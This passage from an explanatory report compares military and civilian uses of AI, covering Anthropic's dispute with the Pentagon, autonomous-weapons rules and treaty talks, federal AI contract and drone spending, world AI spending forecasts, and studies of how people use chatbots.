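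The two companies' limits would differ most if the rules changed. If the Pentagon decided next year that a drone no longer needed human control, a contract that banned autonomous weapons would still ban them, but one that followed Pentagon policy would allow them.

According to news reports, Elon Musk's xAI and later Google also accepted terms that allowed any lawful use. In 2018, after the protests over Maven, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Some staff at these companies disagreed with their employers, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

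### Rules on autonomous weapons

Much therefore depends on the rules the Pentagon sets for itself. A directive from January 2023 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander might satisfy it by choosing the area, time and kind of target, then letting the weapon find its own targets within those limits. Senior officials must review most such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

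No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva for more than a decade under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. A group of experts has drafted possible terms for an agreement and was due to report to a conference in November 2026. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

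The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions aren't binding. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a resolution in one of its committees that called for progress towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Countries that don't build these weapons could sign a treaty without the countries that do, as many did with landmines. Such a treaty might stigmatize the weapons, but it would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use them.

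### Whether states or firms decide

After Anthropic refused, another company supplied the Pentagon with a model it could use for any lawful purpose. Several companies sell models of similar quality, so one company's refusal causes the Pentagon little trouble beyond that of switching. Switching from Claude was a real but temporary disruption, since removing it was meant to take up to six months.

The leading companies would have far more power if they acted together. If none of them would sell a model for autonomous weapons, the government would have to accept the limit, use a weaker model, build its own or force a company to cooperate. But such an agreement would be fragile, like one between employers not to automate, because any company could win the contracts by breaking it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the maximum value of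 its Pentagon agreement, which presumably makes its competitors more reluctant to set similar limits.

Companies have much more say over what general models can do. Anthropic and Google built Claude and Gemini for ordinary customers before offering versions for government, and nothing in the dispute suggests that the Pentagon asked for their main abilities. Armies have more influence over drones and targeting systems because they are the main customers.

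In the United States, at least, the government mostly decides how the military uses AI, but the capabilities of general AI depend mostly on companies and their civilian customers. The courts have not settled how much a company may lose for refusing. If the September ruling survives, suppliers will have a strong reason to drop such limits before anyone asks them to, and the public may never hear about the next disagreement.

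## How spending and everyday use divide between civilian and security purposes

The American government makes the final decisions about how its soldiers use AI, but it buys only a small part of the AI that companies sell. Its small share of the market is easy to miss because nearly all the money in its AI contracts goes to military work.

### What the federal contracts add up to

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Department of Defense accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value, or 98.9 per cent by the researchers' calculation. The health department had $138 million and NASA $45 million.

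Defence has a smaller share of the number of contracts, at 1,319, or 76 per cent. The 98.9 per cent is its share of what agencies could spend, so defence didn't necessarily receive 98.9 per cent of the $7.2 billion.

For every dollar obligated, there is nearly $13 of potential value, mostly in contracts that set a ceiling and leave the price of each order until later. OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, but the Pentagon initially obligated just under $2 million. If a health agency had obligated $50 million, the Pentagon would have committed about a twenty-fifth as much, but using the agreement's ceiling would make its spending look four times as large as the agency's.

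The researchers made a similar slip themselves. They report that obligated funds grew by 966 per cent from their 2024 analysis, which fits a starting point of $675 million:

7,200/675 − 1 = 9.67

or about 967 per cent with these rounded figures. But *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives the starting point as $355 million, which would mean growth of more than 1,900 per cent. That number is the potential value from their 2022 analysis. Their summary for IBM, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, has the correct $675 million. Even the correct growth rate is rough, because the latest contracts cover about 30 months and the previous batch covered about 20.

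Searching for the words "artificial intelligence" also misses some purchases. Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that commands mostly buy AI software with money from the general budget that also pays for training and maintenance, and such contracts may not mention AI. Lackey's company sells this kind of software and wants Congress to fund it separately. The search can also overstate AI spending, since it counts the full value of a large contract that includes only a little AI.

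### The $54.6 billion request for drones

The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It received $225.9 million in 2026. For the 2027 financial year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much.

That comparison exaggerates the growth of military autonomy, because other parts of the Pentagon were already buying autonomous systems. The Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for them in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The increase from that figure is about fourfold.

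Much of the money would not have bought AI. Officials said $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack). They gave no breakdown, so people outside the Pentagon can't tell how much was for software and how much for airframes, motors and transport. If a fifth were for AI, that would be about $11 billion.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that only $1 billion of the Pentagon's drone request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The Pentagon would have had up to five years to commit that $53.6 billion, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*.

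Congress has shown little interest in providing the reconciliation money. McDougal (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, found in August that none of the three defence committees to have published a bill had included it. The House Appropriations Committee offered DAWG $1 billion. The Senate's draft, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, adds $3 billion to the regular budget for DAWG's work, spread across the armed services.

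The Senate committee preferred regular funding for practical reasons. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that stopgap budgets don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation, and that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

In November, House Republicans said the whole $350 billion defence package had no chance of passing unless it came with spending cuts (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Senate leaders still called it an option, but Democrats take control of the House in January. Congress had also not passed a full-year budget by 30 November. Trapnell (2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*) reported that funding would run out on 11 December and that another temporary extension was likely.

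DAWG may still get more than the committees offered. The Pentagon said in June that it would consider cutting conventional weapons to protect its drone spending (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). But the $54.6 billion is what the Pentagon wanted, so it doesn't count as spending.

### Comparison with world spending on AI

In January 2026 the research company Gartner (2026) forecast that the world would spend $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026 and $3.3 trillion in 2027. The $7.2 billion in obligated federal funds is about 0.3 per cent of the 2026 forecast, and the DAWG request is about 1.7 per cent of the 2027 forecast.

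Both percentages are rough, and most corrections would lower them. The contracts cover two and a half years, so the obligated funds come to about $2.9 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent. Spread over five years, DAWG's money would come to about $11 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent. Gartner has also raised its forecasts. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026) gives the November figures as $2.75 trillion for 2026 and $4.05 trillion for 2027. The 2027 figure would reduce the DAWG request to 1.3 per cent.

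However, the world total includes a lot of spending that does not come from ordinary customers. In November Gartner expected infrastructure, such as servers and chips, to make up 59 per cent of the 2027 total. Technology companies are building much of this in the hope of future demand. Gartner may also count some money twice, because it includes both the servers that cloud companies buy and the computing that customers rent from them. The military share therefore depends on which spending total it is compared with.

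| World AI spending in 2026 | Amount | $7.2 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, January forecast | $2,528 billion | 0.3% |
| Everything, November forecast | $2,746 billion | 0.3% |
| Everything except infrastructure, November forecast | $1,183 billion | 0.6% |
| AI models and platforms only, July forecast | $64 billion | 11% |

The $64 billion in the last row is what Gartner expects customers to spend on models and on platforms for building AI systems. That figure is too narrow for a fair comparison with federal contracts, which also pay for a lot of professional services. Total spending without infrastructure is probably a fairer comparison, and the federal share of it is still below 1 per cent.

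### How much would have to be missing

These figures leave out secret programmes, other countries and most police forces. The gap would have to be enormous to make security the main use of AI by money. Take the 2027 forecast of $3,300 billion and count the whole DAWG request, about $55 billion, as security spending. If the missing money is already in Gartner's total under a civilian label, security reaches half the total only if the missing amount is

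3,300/2 − 55 = 1,595

or about $1.6 trillion. If Gartner left the money out altogether, it has to match all the civilian spending, so the missing amount is

(3,300 − 55) − 55 = 3,190

or about $3.2 trillion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put all the world's military spending at about $2.7 trillion in 2024.

Security could be the largest single purpose of AI spending with much less than half of the total. If civilian spending were divided equally among four purposes, security would overtake each of them at $660 billion, about a quarter of the world's military budgets. Even that is well above any plausible estimate of security spending on AI. The Senate's 2027 bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, a rough ceiling on secret American spending. But $203 billion of that is for pay and benefits, and most of the rest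 buys things like ships, missiles, fuel and repairs.

China is harder to assess because it publishes so little. The Stockholm institute estimated China's military spending at $314 billion in 2024, and the country's public security budget is roughly $200 billion. If China spent a tenth of each on AI, the total would be about $50 billion, close to the DAWG request.

Police budgets also go mostly to staff. Congress approved nearly $70 billion for immigration enforcement in the summer of 2026, while the contract for ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose whom to deport, was about $30 million.

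If every country spent a tenth of its military budget on AI, and police, border and intelligence agencies spent another $100 billion, the total would be $370 billion, or about 11 per cent of the 2027 forecast. This estimate is generous because a tenth is a high guess. Even the DAWG request, including all its airframes and motors, was under 4 per cent of the Pentagon's total request.

Infrastructure spending is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same data centre can serve both a bank and an army. The simplest solution is to split its cost in proportion to use. If military work takes up 2 per cent of a $1 billion data centre's computing time, $20 million of the cost is military. By this method, security agencies would have to use about half the world's AI computing to account for half the infrastructure spending.

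The definition of surveillance affects this division more than secrecy does. Advertising that predicts what people will buy is surveillance in the sense used here, and Zuboff would include it. Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, spent about $72 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $91 billion. Their combined spending equals 9 per cent of Gartner's figure for world AI spending that year, and is more than 20 times everything agencies had obligated under the American contracts. Not all of it was for advertising or even for AI, since both companies also run chatbots and Google rents computers to other firms. Even so, advertising supports the claim that surveillance is AI's main use by spending much better than policing does.

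### Who pays the AI companies

Revenue is a better guide to who pays for AI now than spending on data centres, though companies publish little about it. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 70 per cent of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers who use ChatGPT. Reuters reported that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. These shares may have changed since, especially as more firms pay for coding agents.

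Military customers account for a tiny part of Anthropic's sales. The company's two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, even if the Pentagon used every option. That is about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's total sales, which were running at about $14 billion a year by February 2026.

Specialist companies can rely much more on government customers. Governments provided about 55 per cent of Palantir's $2.9 billion revenue in 2024, though some of that came from civilian agencies such as health services. An engineer at Palantir could reasonably say that AI is mainly for governments, although Anthropic's accounts would offer little evidence for that view.

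We can't tell from civilian revenue whether AI replaces workers or assists them. A law firm pays the same subscription whether it uses the model to avoid hiring a junior lawyer or to help the ones it has. To find out, we have to look at what people ask AI to do.

### What people use chatbots for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to classify messages without any researcher reading them. In June 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day, and 73 per cent had nothing to do with paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from about 213 million a day to 716 million, but private use grew even faster.

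Nearly 80 per cent of conversations with the most popular chatbot were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only about 4 per cent of messages were about programming. By volume, people mainly used it for help similar to what they used to get from a search engine, a reference book or a friend, not to replace workers or watch people.

These figures leave out business accounts, so they understate how much people use AI for work. They also date from before coding agents became reliable, and one request to an agent can now start hours of work. Programming's share would be much larger if usage were measured in hours of work completed instead of messages sent.

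The study also separated messages in which users sought advice or information ("asking") from those in which they wanted ChatGPT to produce something ("doing"). Asking made up 49 per cent of messages and doing 40 per cent, with the rest mostly conversation. Doing made up 56 per cent of work messages. But in about two thirds of writing requests, users wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on text they had supplied, which is closer to assisting a writer than to replacing one.

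Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, measures delegation more directly. In its November 2025 sample, users of the Claude app worked with the model in 52 per cent of conversations and handed the task over in 45 per cent. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software handed over about three quarters of tasks. The difference is unsurprising, since a company using Claude to sort 10,000 invoices wouldn't want an employee to discuss each one with it.

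Delegating a task to AI doesn't always replace a worker. A student who asks Claude for a birthday poem would not otherwise have hired a poet. An accountant who works with Claude all day, rather than delegating whole tasks to it, may still get enough done that her firm doesn't replace a colleague who retires. Businesses delegate more than individuals do, which supports the view that AI will mainly replace workers, but the figures can't be used to estimate how many jobs it replaces.

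Neither study covers secret military use. Even so, if each of the Pentagon's roughly three million staff sent 50 messages a day, the total would be 150 million, or 6 per cent of ChatGPT's daily messages in mid-2025.

Surveillance could account for more uses of AI than chatbots if every automatic scan counted as a use. London's police scanned 3.1 million faces in a year, and ChatGPT received about that many messages in two minutes. But Shanghai's Pudong district had at least 290,000 cameras. If each one analysed about 9,000 passers-by a day, the district would match ChatGPT's daily messages, though many of those cameras probably don't analyse passers-by.

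### Why neither measure captures gravity or influence

Spending does not measure the harm AI does to people other than its buyers and sellers. The $30 million for ImmigrationOS is about 0.001 per cent of world AI spending in 2026, but a mistake in the system could help to deport someone who has the right to stay. Spending also understates labour substitution when AI costs far less than the people it replaces, as it did for freelancers.

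Counting uses is no better a measure. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is correct, approving all 37,000 people it marked would have counted as 37,000 uses of AI, about the number of messages ChatGPT received in a little over a second.

Customers influence AI development when their purchases change what companies build. A bank may spend heavily on a finished chatbot without affecting its design, whereas the Chinese police probably led companies to develop new commercial software through a tiny share of government contracts. Total spending is therefore a better guide to influence over general models than over drones or face recognition, because the leading laboratories develop general models mostly for their largest market.
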